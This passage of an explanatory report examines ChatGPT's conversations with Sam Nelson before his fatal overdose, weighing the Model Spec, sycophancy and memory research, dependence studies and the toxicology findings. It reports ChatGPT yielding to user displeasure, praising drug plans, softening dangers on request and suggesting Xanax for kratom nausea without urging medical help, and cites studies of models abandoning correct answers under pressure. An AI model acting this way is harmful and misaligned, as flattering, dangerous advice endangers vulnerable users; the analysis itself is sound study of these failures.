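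OpenAI knew the principle was debatable. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), it asked for feedback on this principle in particular, because the principle raised the question of how a model should avoid reinforcing misinformation.

The Spec also said that in conversations about mental health, the model "should not change or quit the conversation". Turner-Scott may have been referring partly to this when she said OpenAI had removed the programming that could end conversations like her son's. But the line follows an instruction to encourage people to seek support, and it was not written about drug questions.

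It is not clear how much the Spec shaped GPT-4o. OpenAI said in the draft that it had not yet used the document in its current form, as SiliconANGLE (2024) also reported. However, parts of the draft came from guidance OpenAI had already used in training. The draft is very unlikely to have shaped GPT-4o, which came out five days later, but the older guidance may have. By spring 2025, OpenAI was scoring answers partly on how well they agreed with the Spec.

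OpenAI replaced the 2024 draft of its Model Spec on 12 February 2025, nine days after the conversation about Xanax and cannabis. A further version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is dated 11 April. On 2 May OpenAI said the Spec "explicitly discourages" sycophancy. The 2024 wording was current during the February conversation but out of date by those in May. A model can keep behaviour from earlier training after a company rewrites its guidelines, so the change does not settle the question in OpenAI's favour.

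The Spec better explains why ChatGPT stopped refusing than why it became enthusiastic. Its instructions to the model were to assume good intentions, keep any refusal to one sentence, and never be preachy. Those instructions probably reduce refusals, but they don't require the model to encourage anyone.

### What happens in long conversations

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and can weaken over long ones. It also said that the software meant to block harmful replies sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI did not explain why the safeguards weaken in long conversations. One likely reason is that a model bases each reply on the whole conversation it can see, so hours of friendly talk about drugs make another friendly reply about drugs more likely.

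*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how models hold up when a user keeps disagreeing. One language model played a stubborn but mistaken user and argued with a second model for up to 25 turns. The simulated user read each reply and chose from 24 tactics, including appeals to emotion, appeals to authority and plain disagreement. Half of the 200 starting questions contained a false fact and half contained a stereotype. A judge model scored every reply from 4, for holding firmly to the correct position, to 0, for stating the false claim as a general truth. The researchers called a score of 0 a collapse.

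| Model | False facts: collapsed within 5 turns | False facts: within 25 turns | Stereotypes: within 5 turns | Stereotypes: within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model did not give the correct position even at the start. In most of the other cases counted, it gave the right answer and later abandoned it. All four models, which are much newer than GPT-4o, did worse the longer the argument went on. A human checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 88.

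Tang and colleagues examined the written reasoning that some models produce before they reply. In at least half of the collapses they checked, and in more than 80% for some models, the reasoning still contained the correct position even though the reply did not. GPT-4o did not write out its reasoning in this way, so nobody can run the same check on Nelson's conversations. But the pattern resembles the last night, when ChatGPT correctly stated the danger of mixing depressants and then suggested Xanax.

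The model gave a weaker reply after 44% of appeals to emotion. It did so after about a fifth of plain disagreements and about a fifth of logical arguments, which were mostly bad. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. Still, Tang and colleagues note that the result matches a 2025 experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warmer made them more likely to validate false beliefs, particularly when the user expressed feelings.

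The models resisted stereotypes better than false facts, and the researchers suggest this is because companies specifically train them not to endorse stereotypes. Models get no comparable training to stand by a correct fact when a user keeps disputing it. Drug advice probably falls between the two. Companies train models to refuse some drug questions, but once a model starts answering, the user can dispute the danger of a particular mixture like any other fact.

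The definition of collapse was strict and would have missed much of what went wrong with Nelson. In one conversation that did not count as a collapse, a model would not say that people from a certain country were thieves but advised a traveller to act as if they were. ChatGPT similarly told Nelson that a combination was unsafe and then advised him on how to take it.

OpenAI has since worked on making ChatGPT safer in long conversations. According to The Decoder, it reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult exchanges about mental health. On 14 May 2026, two days after Nelson's family sued, it published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. In its own tests of long conversations, safe responses had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not say how often the model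 had responded safely before, so readers can't work out from these percentages how often it still fails.

OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT uses only when it detects a serious risk. With these notes, safe responses across separate conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT had kept a fairly similar note about Nelson in its ordinary memory since June 2024, but apparently without any instruction to be more careful because of it.

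The new work covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI named biology and cybersecurity as areas it might try next. Someone who wants to get high without dying does not clearly fit any of these categories.

### What memory adds

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied memory using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot as they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, and a judge model checked whether each reply told the user that they had done anything wrong. They ran the test with no background, with invented conversations, with a student's actual conversations, and with a short profile drawn from those conversations, similar to what ChatGPT's memory might hold.

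The profile usually had the largest effect. It increased excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Llama 4 Scout agreed more after reading the full conversations but not after reading the profile. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either, so memory does not always make a model sycophantic.

The invented conversations contained nothing about the user, yet they made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 9%. Some of the apparent effect of information about the user may therefore come from giving the model a lot of text.

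As in Nelson's situation, but unlike in Tang's experiment, the users in this experiment were not arguing with the model. They described what they had done, and its replies supported them. Nelson also gave ChatGPT far more material than the students did. The busiest student sent 277 messages in two weeks. Nelson's account showed about 1,400 a month at its peak, so he would have sent messages at a higher rate than that student even if half of them were ChatGPT's replies.

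*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared memory systems with simply giving a model the old conversations to read. Across five models and three memory systems, memory made the models more sycophantic, and much of the increase came from the step in which the software extracts details to save. This may be because the software tends to save what the user believes and wants and leave out the model's objections.

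In its account of the April update, OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Willison, who was already suspicious of the then-new feature, concluded only that it might have contributed.

The experiments make it more plausible that Nelson's full history heavily shaped the replies, as SFGATE inferred, but do not prove it for any particular reply. If the space for saved notes was full, ChatGPT may also have been unable to add new ones, leaving its information about him partly out of date.

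### 3 February: the warning about Xanax and cannabis

Nelson asked whether he could safely combine Xanax with cannabis, and mentioned that anxiety stopped him from smoking cannabis normally. ChatGPT sent a long, stern reply saying that it was not safe. After a short exchange, it gave him specific advice, beginning "If you still want to try it".

His later request differed somewhat from the first, so some change in the answer might have been reasonable. A pharmacist might also have said that one version of the plan was less dangerous than another, but probably would not have explained how to carry out either.

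The conversation was short, so OpenAI's account of safeguards weakening in long conversations does little to explain why ChatGPT agreed with Nelson. The April update did not exist yet, so it cannot explain the agreement. ChatGPT's memory contained notes about Nelson's interest in drugs and about his serious drug problem, and the second should have made ChatGPT more careful.

This looks most like a model giving way to a user's mild displeasure, as the complaint alleges. Preference training can produce that habit, and the flat-Earth example could have reinforced it if OpenAI was using the 2024 Spec in training by then. The words "If you still want to try it" also fit the Spec's general approach of letting the model suggest a better course while respecting the user's final decision. The Spec is a better explanation for this conversation than for the other two, though its own drug example contains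 no instructions for use.

### 26 May: the night on cough syrup

ChatGPT seems to have been helpful from the start that night. SFGATE reports that it wrote Nelson a plan based on how intoxicated he wanted to be, and said the plan would reduce anxiety and "bad vibes". The remark about being stuck in a loop came later, and the praise came nearly ten hours after that. OpenAI's explanation requires that a safeguard worked at first and then weakened, but the published excerpts from that night don't show this. The excerpts may leave out an early refusal, but if they don't, the length of the conversation can't explain why ChatGPT agreed to help.

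Nelson didn't have to argue for approval either. He mentioned that he might take more next time, and ChatGPT congratulated him. Tang and colleagues note that researchers have found praising a user and giving in to a user's claims to be separate behaviours in language models, so experiments in which a user keeps arguing are a poor guide to this night. The study of students' conversations is more relevant because it measured whether models approve of people who have not asked them to back down.

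Training that rewards pleasing answers is the best explanation for the praise. Someone who has just described a plan would probably give a thumbs-up to a reply that called the plan smart. Memory and the length of the conversation may also have contributed, as ChatGPT referred to what Nelson had told it "over the last 9 hours". OpenAI's Model Spec does not explain the praise at all, because by this date it discouraged sycophancy.

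### 17 May: from emergency to reassurance

OpenAI's account of long conversations fits this one best. ChatGPT began by telling Nelson's friend that his life was in danger. Over the next ten hours, it kept warning Nelson about the amounts he was taking, but it also advised him on lowering his tolerance to strengthen Xanax's effect and told him that Xanax could relieve nausea from kratom. The advice about nausea was not isolated, because ChatGPT made nearly the same suggestion two weeks later, on the night he died.

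The questions had also changed. The friend had described an overdose, while Nelson later asked about blurred vision without presenting it as an emergency. A model that judged his question by itself might have found it fairly harmless, but the whole conversation made it more worrying, because this was a new symptom in someone who had apparently taken a huge overdose the night before.

The last step looks more like sycophancy. When Nelson said he did not want to worry, ChatGPT acknowledged that the drugs might be depressing his nervous system but called the feeling normal. It softened the relevant fact to suit him, as the models in Tang's experiment often did after an emotional appeal. But it could also have given this reply simply because he had asked it to leave out the medical dangers, and companies train chatbots to follow instructions. A model that put his safety first would have refused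 to leave them out, whether or not it answered the rest of his question.

A researcher with the complete logs and developer access to GPT-4o could test these explanations by giving the model the 17 May conversation up to the question about blurred vision and collecting a few hundred replies. They could then repeat the test, leaving out one thing each time (the earlier hours, the saved notes, or the request not to be worried), to see which omission brought the warning back. Even if the exact version Nelson used is gone, an approximate answer would be better evidence than the excerpts.

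## Whether validating chatbots make people dependent

ChatGPT approved of Nelson's plans, and critics say this made him dependent on it. Another possible explanation is that lonely or troubled people talk to chatbots more, however the chatbots respond. Several large experiments since late 2024 support a modest version of the critics' claim. People trust an agreeable chatbot more and want to use it again, and they grow somewhat more attached to a friendly one. The evidence that such chatbots distance people from their friends is much weaker.

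### How researchers measure dependence

Researchers mostly rely on questionnaires. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured four things separately in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Loneliness (scored 1 to 4) is how isolated someone feels. Socialisation (0 to 5) is how much contact they have with family and friends. Emotional dependence (1 to 5) combines distress at being apart from the chatbot with a feeling of needing it. Problematic use is compulsive use that damages someone's health or social life. Someone with many friends can still feel lonely, and someone who spends hours with a chatbot may not mind when it goes offline.

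The questions about problematic use come from research on internet and gaming addiction. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, trace them further back to the criteria for substance use disorders. The questions cover, for example, whether a person is preoccupied with the chatbot, loses sleep over it, hides it from others or turns to it to relieve anxiety. Some researchers object that such questions can make an enthusiast look ill. They would call heavy use a problem only with clear evidence that the person has lost control of it and is suffering as a result.

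*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) also includes a test of behaviour, because people are imperfect judges of their own habits. After a month of regular conversations, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. They rated their sadness at parting at 66 on a 100-point scale, compared with 36 for the rest. In a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once, the odds of a goodbye were about half as high.

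### Why heavy use does not settle the cause

Several studies have found that the heaviest chatbot users are also lonelier, but this is weak evidence that chatbots cause loneliness, because lonely people may use them more. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot that has no effect on anyone, and 200 of them were lonely to begin with. If half of the lonely people and a tenth of the others use it heavily, 100 of the 180 heavy users (56%) will be lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 light users (12%).

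Heavy chatbot use and withdrawal from family can also have a common cause. Nelson's drug use may have given him more questions for ChatGPT and more to hide from his family. If so, he could have messaged ChatGPT more and withdrawn from his family without either causing the other.

The best remedy is to assign people to different chatbots at random, so that the groups start out alike on average. Researchers can also follow the same people for months to see which change comes first, but this gives weaker evidence. A breakup, for instance, might make someone talk to a chatbot more one week and feel lonelier the next.

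### The MIT and OpenAI studies

Fang's team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, the model Nelson used. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked.

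The table gives regression coefficients adjusted for each person's starting score. A plus sign means a higher score after four weeks.

| Outcome | More time per day | Neutral voice, compared with text | Expressive voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with other people | −0.05 | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
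| Emotional dependence | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

People who spent more time with ChatGPT did worse on all four measures. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* summarized the research by saying that the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst outcomes. But the participants chose how long to talk, so this result is a correlation. Some may have talked to ChatGPT more because they were getting lonelier for other reasons.

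The results for voice and topic, which were assigned at random, don't fit the idea that warmth makes people dependent. The expressive voice was friendlier than the neutral one, yet its users became less dependent than people who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but also less dependent. But ChatGPT validated people's feelings in about 15% of its text messages, compared with 11% in the expressive voice and 9% in the neutral one. That could help explain why dependence was higher with text, though text and voice differ in many other ways.

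The comparisons also assume that people spent equal time using each version, although they talked to the expressive voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and typed for 4.4. If a pleasant voice led people to talk longer, and talking longer made them dependent, the table would understate the voice's effect.

Every participant used a chatbot, so nobody knows how they would have fared without one. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, which the researchers say might reflect holidays or the season. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, while Nelson's cough syrup conversation lasted nearly ten hours.

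In one exploratory result that resembles Nelson's case, people who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it by the end of the trial. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence than conversations on topics the users chose. Nelson asked many practical questions and reportedly believed that ChatGPT had to be right, so he may resemble these users more than he resembles a lonely person looking for company. But Fang and colleagues measured trust at the end of the trial, so dependence could have produced the trust.

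*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of ordinary use, applied automated classifiers to more than 3 million conversations. It compared the heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of the feature's users. The heavy users' conversations generally contained more emotional content, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of it.

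The two groups gave similar answers to a survey, which 4,076 people completed. Heavy users were only slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend or to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. The survey was a voluntary pop-up, so people who felt strongly about ChatGPT may have been more willing to answer.

One of the classifiers looked for pet names, so it would probably have flagged ChatGPT's "pookie" message to Nelson. The flag would have described the message correctly, but it would have been weak evidence that he depended on ChatGPT.

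This project was OpenAI's first study of users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to The New York Times. The researchers published both papers about two months before Nelson died. By then OpenAI knew that heavy use was correlated with dependence, but not whether one caused the other.

### Whether agreement brings people back

Neither study varied how much ChatGPT agreed with people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did so in two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

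Researchers first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with human advisers. The models endorsed what people had done or planned to do 49% more often than the advisers did. When a statement described something harmful or irresponsible, the models endorsed it in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. After eight rounds, the people whose chatbot took their side felt about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than the others. They were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the quarrel. They trusted the chatbot's ability 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

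In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel. A friendly, human-like tone made no clear difference to how right they felt, and whether they thought the reply came from a person or from AI made no difference. Agreement had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. These results weaken the lawyers' argument that GPT-4o's human-like manner made it harder for Nelson to judge its advice. They fit better with the reason he reportedly gave for trusting ChatGPT, which was its access to the internet.

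Despite the title, these experiments measured trust and the intention to return after a single reply or conversation, not emotional dependence. The comparison chatbot was also openly disapproving, so part of the difference may exist because people dislike being told off. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, avoided both problems. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations with an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or used no chatbot for the study. The researchers removed approving language from the neutral version's replies. They chose topics where approval could do harm, including unhealthy coping habits.

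People with the agreeable chatbot became more inclined than the neutral group to take personal problems to it instead of to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but they spent just as much time with other people. The effects were no stronger in people with weak social networks, which counts against the idea that only isolated people are susceptible.

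These are small differences. They appeared after only three weeks, though, and with a chatbot that remembered nothing between conversations.

In a shorter experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to discuss a problem with an agreeable or neutral chatbot. Those given the agreeable one were more likely to feel they had talked the problem through enough. They also expected to have to work harder to be understood by someone close to them. A chatbot could therefore displace a friend even if the user isn't attached to it, because the user has less left to say.

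Kirk and colleagues came closer to measuring dependence. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to vary how much it acted as if it wanted a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or expressing interest in the person. This friendliness is different from agreement, but ChatGPT offered Nelson both.

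The friendlier versions increased people's sadness at parting and their wish for future AI company, each by about 6 points out of 100. People found these versions less engaging over the weeks. Overall, 23% of participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. They estimated that a friendly version produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional.

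Attachment was strongest when the model was moderately friendly, and typical models released in 2025 were not far below that level. Letting the model remember earlier conversations made little difference. That counts against the lawyers' claim that memory deepened Nelson's dependency, although a model has much less to remember from a month of short conversations than from his two years of use.

### Loneliness over a year

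For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. They found some evidence that people who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for company, and that people who increased their use later felt lonelier. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, even small increases in use made a difference.

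The evidence that chatbots cause loneliness is weaker because it depends on a single question about feeling isolated. Chatbot use did not predict a significant decline in a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and warn against drawing strong conclusions.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, twice, about 12 months apart. People who stayed heavily involved with their chatbots had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. This is consistent with chatbots displacing friends. But the researchers measured both in-person time and well-being in the follow-up survey, so loneliness or unhappiness could have come first. Only 439 of the original 1,182 people answered the second survey.

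Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier study by the same group, which reported lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. This suggests that such people may be most at risk. Nelson had a large circle of friends, so he does not obviously fit that description.

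Suh and colleagues asked 114 adults why they used AI, then asked them about problematic use a year later. Loneliness at the start was almost unrelated to later problematic use, with a correlation of 0.03. Wanting company from AI (0.51) and wanting to escape from problems (0.43) predicted it much better. What people used AI for also mattered more than how often they used it. Those who used it to manage their feelings or get through difficulties reported the most problematic use, but the researchers asked about these uses and problematic use in the same survey, so either could have come first.

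These results suggest that people don't have to be lonely to develop a problem with chatbots. But the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect of loneliness, and only three participants were under 26. Few people had serious trouble, with just seven scoring above the middle of the scale.

### Studies that found a benefit or no effect

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the Journal of Consumer Research, reports that AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person did. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's coverage of the paper, the researcher Julian De Freitas warns that chatbots for lonely groups, such as older people and young men, would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation.

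*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the researchers found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

Suh's participants came from a five-week experiment in 2024 that also found little sign of dependence. The researchers asked 89 people to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day. These people became more attached to it but reported no increase in dependence.

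Both sets of findings can be right. A chatbot might make someone less lonely for an evening but also give them less reason to call a friend. A few weeks may also be too short for dependence to develop, and volunteers who talk to a chatbot because a researcher pays them may respond differently from people who seek one out at night.

### How many people are attached to ChatGPT

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to it. It found such signs in 0.03% of messages. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI gave the same percentage for people whose conversations explicitly indicated suicidal planning or intent, and TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) also converted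 it to more than a million.

The true number could be much lower or higher. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to detect enough of the real cases. If its software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 1,000, about 800,000 people, two-thirds of the total, would be false positives. The software must also miss some people, and a weekly figure leaves out anyone who was attached a month earlier but not that week.

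OpenAI's estimate covers only unhealthy attachment, and ordinary emotional use is far more common. Before the trial, 33% of the British participants told Kirk's team they had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% said they did so daily.

### Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg

Two other families have said ChatGPT took the place of human help. Adam Raine, whose parents also sued OpenAI, first used it for schoolwork, as Nelson did, and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. His parents' complaint quotes a reply telling him that his brother knew only the side of him he chose to show, while ChatGPT had seen everything.

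Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry before she died by suicide in early 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote in The New York Times that ChatGPT had urged Sophie to seek professional help. Sophie had a human therapist but hid her suicidal thoughts from them. Reiley believed ChatGPT had made it easier for Sophie to conceal how bad things were, but did not say that it killed her daughter.

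Nelson's case differs from both. In the published excerpts, he does not say he wants to die, and ChatGPT does not claim to know him better than his family did. He also eventually told his mother about his drug use. But all three told ChatGPT things they were hiding from people who might have helped. That can be dangerous even for someone who could easily give up the chatbot.

The public knows about these three people because they died. A student who told ChatGPT about his drug use, then told his mother and recovered, would probably never appear in a news report. Researchers cannot tell from three deaths, however similar, whether dependence makes harm more likely. They would have to compare how often dependent and non-dependent users come to harm.

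### Signs of dependency in Nelson's case

The signs in the table come from the research on problematic use that Suh and colleagues describe.

| Sign | What the published evidence shows about Nelson |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with the chatbot | Very heavy use in his last months, but on all kinds of subjects |
| Distress when it is unavailable | No evidence |
| Needing more for the same satisfaction | His use grew for two years, but no excerpt suggests that it satisfied him less |
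| Loss of control over time spent | One remark about being "stuck in a loop", typed while he was on cough syrup |
| Decline in studies or friendships | Good grades and many friends, though his mother believes he was withdrawing |
| Loss of interest in other activities | No evidence; he played video games on his last evening |
| Use to relieve low mood or worry | He vented frustrations and asked ChatGPT for answers that would not worry him |
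| Hiding the use from others | His parents knew about the homework but not about the drug questions |

The clearest sign of dependence is that Nelson used ChatGPT to make himself feel better. This was a reason for concern, because people in Suh's study who used AI this way also reported more problems. But most people in the study reported few problems, and the other signs in Nelson's case are either ambiguous or missing.

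The most important gap is that the excerpts don't show Nelson distressed at being without ChatGPT, because such distress is central to how Fang's team measured emotional dependence. The excerpts are selective, but his family's lawyers were trying to show that he was dependent and would have had good reason to quote a message expressing such distress if they had found one. He may also never have been without ChatGPT long enough to miss it. No published account describes him trying to cut down, so nobody knows how hard he would have found it.

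The "best friend" remark by Sam Nelson's mother is evidence of attachment, but a parent could not fill in the researchers' questionnaires from a transcript, because respondents have to report their own feelings.

The experiments can't fill these gaps, partly because their effects are small compared with the differences between people. Ibrahim's agreeable chatbot lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives by about a fifth of a standard deviation. At that size, a random person from the agreeable group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

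Kirk's figures have the same limitation. They imply that roughly 25% of people with a friendly chatbot came to want it more while liking it less, compared with 21% of people with a cold one. So about five in six of those who showed this pattern with a friendly chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too. Even if Nelson had clearly shown the pattern, nobody could tell from these averages whether ChatGPT's friendliness caused it.

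Nelson also differed greatly from most of the participants. Fang's volunteers were 40 on average and spent about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, whereas Nelson was a depressed 19-year-old who used drugs heavily and sometimes talked to it for hours while intoxicated. ChatGPT may have affected him much more strongly than it affected them, but no researcher could ethically run an experiment to find out. A psychologist could learn more from his friends and his complete logs, which would show whether he ever went several days without ChatGPT and what he wrote when he came back.

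## Whether the relationship contributed to his death

ChatGPT could have contributed to Nelson's death even if he was never dependent on it. His family's complaint, quoted by Gizmodo, alleges that "Sam died by taking the medical advice ChatGPT was programmed to provide." That claim concerns his last night. His mother and other critics also believe that months of encouragement from ChatGPT made him take more drugs or feel safer taking them, and that his attachment to it kept him from people who could have helped. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

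### The last two days

Nelson was home in San Jose for the summer and had told his mother in May that he was in trouble. SFGATE first reports that he confided in her about drugs and alcohol, but later mentions only his struggles with alcohol. If he spoke only about drinking, neither she nor the clinic had much reason to warn him about Xanax and kratom.

On Friday 30 May they visited the clinic and left with a plan to continue his treatment. That evening she took him to Panda Express, and afterwards he stayed up playing video games.

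Nelson began his last conversation with ChatGPT by asking about 7-OH, a more potent relative of kratom, and then told it how much kratom he had taken. ChatGPT called the amount excessive and said he had developed a high tolerance, according to PPC Land. At 12:21 a.m., according to SFGATE, he asked, "Can xanax alleviate kratom induced nausea in small amounts?"

ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he had not had other depressants, such as alcohol. It then said his "Best Move Right Now" was to sip cold lemon water, lie down propped up, and take a stated amount of Xanax if his symptoms felt intense or he was anxious. Nelson had long suffered from anxiety, so he could easily have decided that he met this last condition.

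ChatGPT ended by offering more help if he still felt sick after an hour, and mentioned a possible combination with Benadryl, a sedating allergy medicine. Tech Justice Law says it also encouraged him to go to a dark, quiet room. This ordinary advice for nausea is dangerous for someone whose breathing may fail, because nobody is likely to notice. Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT never told him to seek urgent medical attention.

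PPC Land's summary of the complaint adds that his symptoms worsened and included blurred vision and hiccups, which can be a sign of shallow breathing. If he described these to ChatGPT that night, its failure to tell him to get help was much more serious. But SFGATE places the blurred vision in the 17 May conversation and does not mention hiccups, so it is unclear which symptoms he described to ChatGPT that night.

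At about 1:45 p.m. on Saturday, more than 13 hours after the question about nausea, Turner-Scott went to ask Nelson whether he wanted anything from Costco. He was not breathing and his lips were blue. She pounded on his chest to try to restart his heart while his stepfather called 911. Paramedics could not revive him.

### What killed him

The toxicology report came a couple of weeks later. SFGATE reports that Nelson died from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which probably depressed his central nervous system until he asphyxiated. His blood alcohol level was more than one and a half times California's legal limit for driving.

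The brainstem, at the base of the brain, keeps people breathing while they sleep. It speeds up breathing when carbon dioxide in the blood rises. Opioids weaken this response, and kratom's main compounds act on the same receptors as opioids. Xanax and alcohol strengthen GABA, a chemical signal that quiets nerve cells throughout the brain. Someone who takes all three suppresses his breathing in more than one way at once, so amounts he has survived separately can kill him when combined.

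His breaths become slow and shallow, and the oxygen in his blood falls. This would normally wake a sleeper, but a heavily sedated person may not wake, and eventually the heart stops. Tolerance protects people less than they tend to expect, because they can get used to a drug's pleasant effects faster than to its effect on breathing.

It is not certain which kratom product Nelson took. SFGATE says he may have been using 7-OH, since he had asked about it that night. A finding of "kratom" does not show which product he took, because the body converts some of kratom's main compound into 7-OH. A laboratory would have to compare the levels of both compounds.

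SFGATE and PPC Land also differ by a factor of a thousand on how much he told ChatGPT he had taken, because SFGATE gives the amount in grams and PPC Land in milligrams. PPC Land probably made a mistake. But sellers usually measure leaf kratom in grams and concentrated 7-OH in milligrams, so his original message could help identify which product he took.

### The last answer

The best evidence that ChatGPT's answer affected what Nelson did is that he asked about Xanax before taking it, which suggests that he was still deciding. ChatGPT agreed that it could help and named an amount, though he had not asked for one, and he died with Xanax in his body. The answer also treated his nausea as a discomfort to manage at home, which would have eased his worry.

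Craig Smolin, the toxicologist who reviewed the advice for SFGATE, said he would never recommend that someone using kratom take any amount of another depressant such as Xanax. He also said that AI "can't pick up on verbal cues or body language". A nurse on the phone might have heard that Nelson had been drinking, which ChatGPT could not tell from his typed messages. Smolin's assessment establishes that the advice was bad, but SFGATE does not report him saying that Nelson followed it or that he would have lived without it.

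Nobody has published evidence of when Nelson took the Xanax. He could have taken it before asking ChatGPT and wanted reassurance. He had also combined Xanax and kratom two weeks earlier, when ChatGPT told him that Xanax could relieve nausea from kratom, so he may have been checking something he already believed. That would make the last answer less important, but ChatGPT could still have contributed to his death, because its earlier answer may have given him the idea.

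The best point in OpenAI's favour is that ChatGPT told Nelson not to take Xanax if he had been drinking. SFGATE concludes from the toxicology report that he did not follow the advice. He had survived taking kratom and Xanax together on 17 May, so alcohol may have made the combination fatal. But ChatGPT left the most important safety check to a 19-year-old who, if he was already drunk when he read the warning, was in a poor state to apply it.

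Alcohol and kratom might have killed him even without Xanax. Tech Justice Law calls the amount of Xanax that ChatGPT recommended "lethal", but the published toxicology findings don't include how much of each drug was in his blood, so they can't support that claim.

A bare refusal might not have saved him, since he might have taken Xanax anyway. The fuller answer that supporters of the pharmacist model propose would have had a better chance. On the published evidence, ChatGPT's actual reply probably influenced him, because he asked a specific question and the reply was encouraging. It is much less certain that he would have lived without it.

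The full toxicology report could settle part of this. If his Xanax level was far above what the suggested amount would produce, he took much more than ChatGPT recommended, while a level close to it would support the family. A pathologist could also judge whether the alcohol and kratom alone were enough to kill him, and estimate when he died. The times of his last messages to ChatGPT and to friends might show when he took the Xanax.

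### The months before

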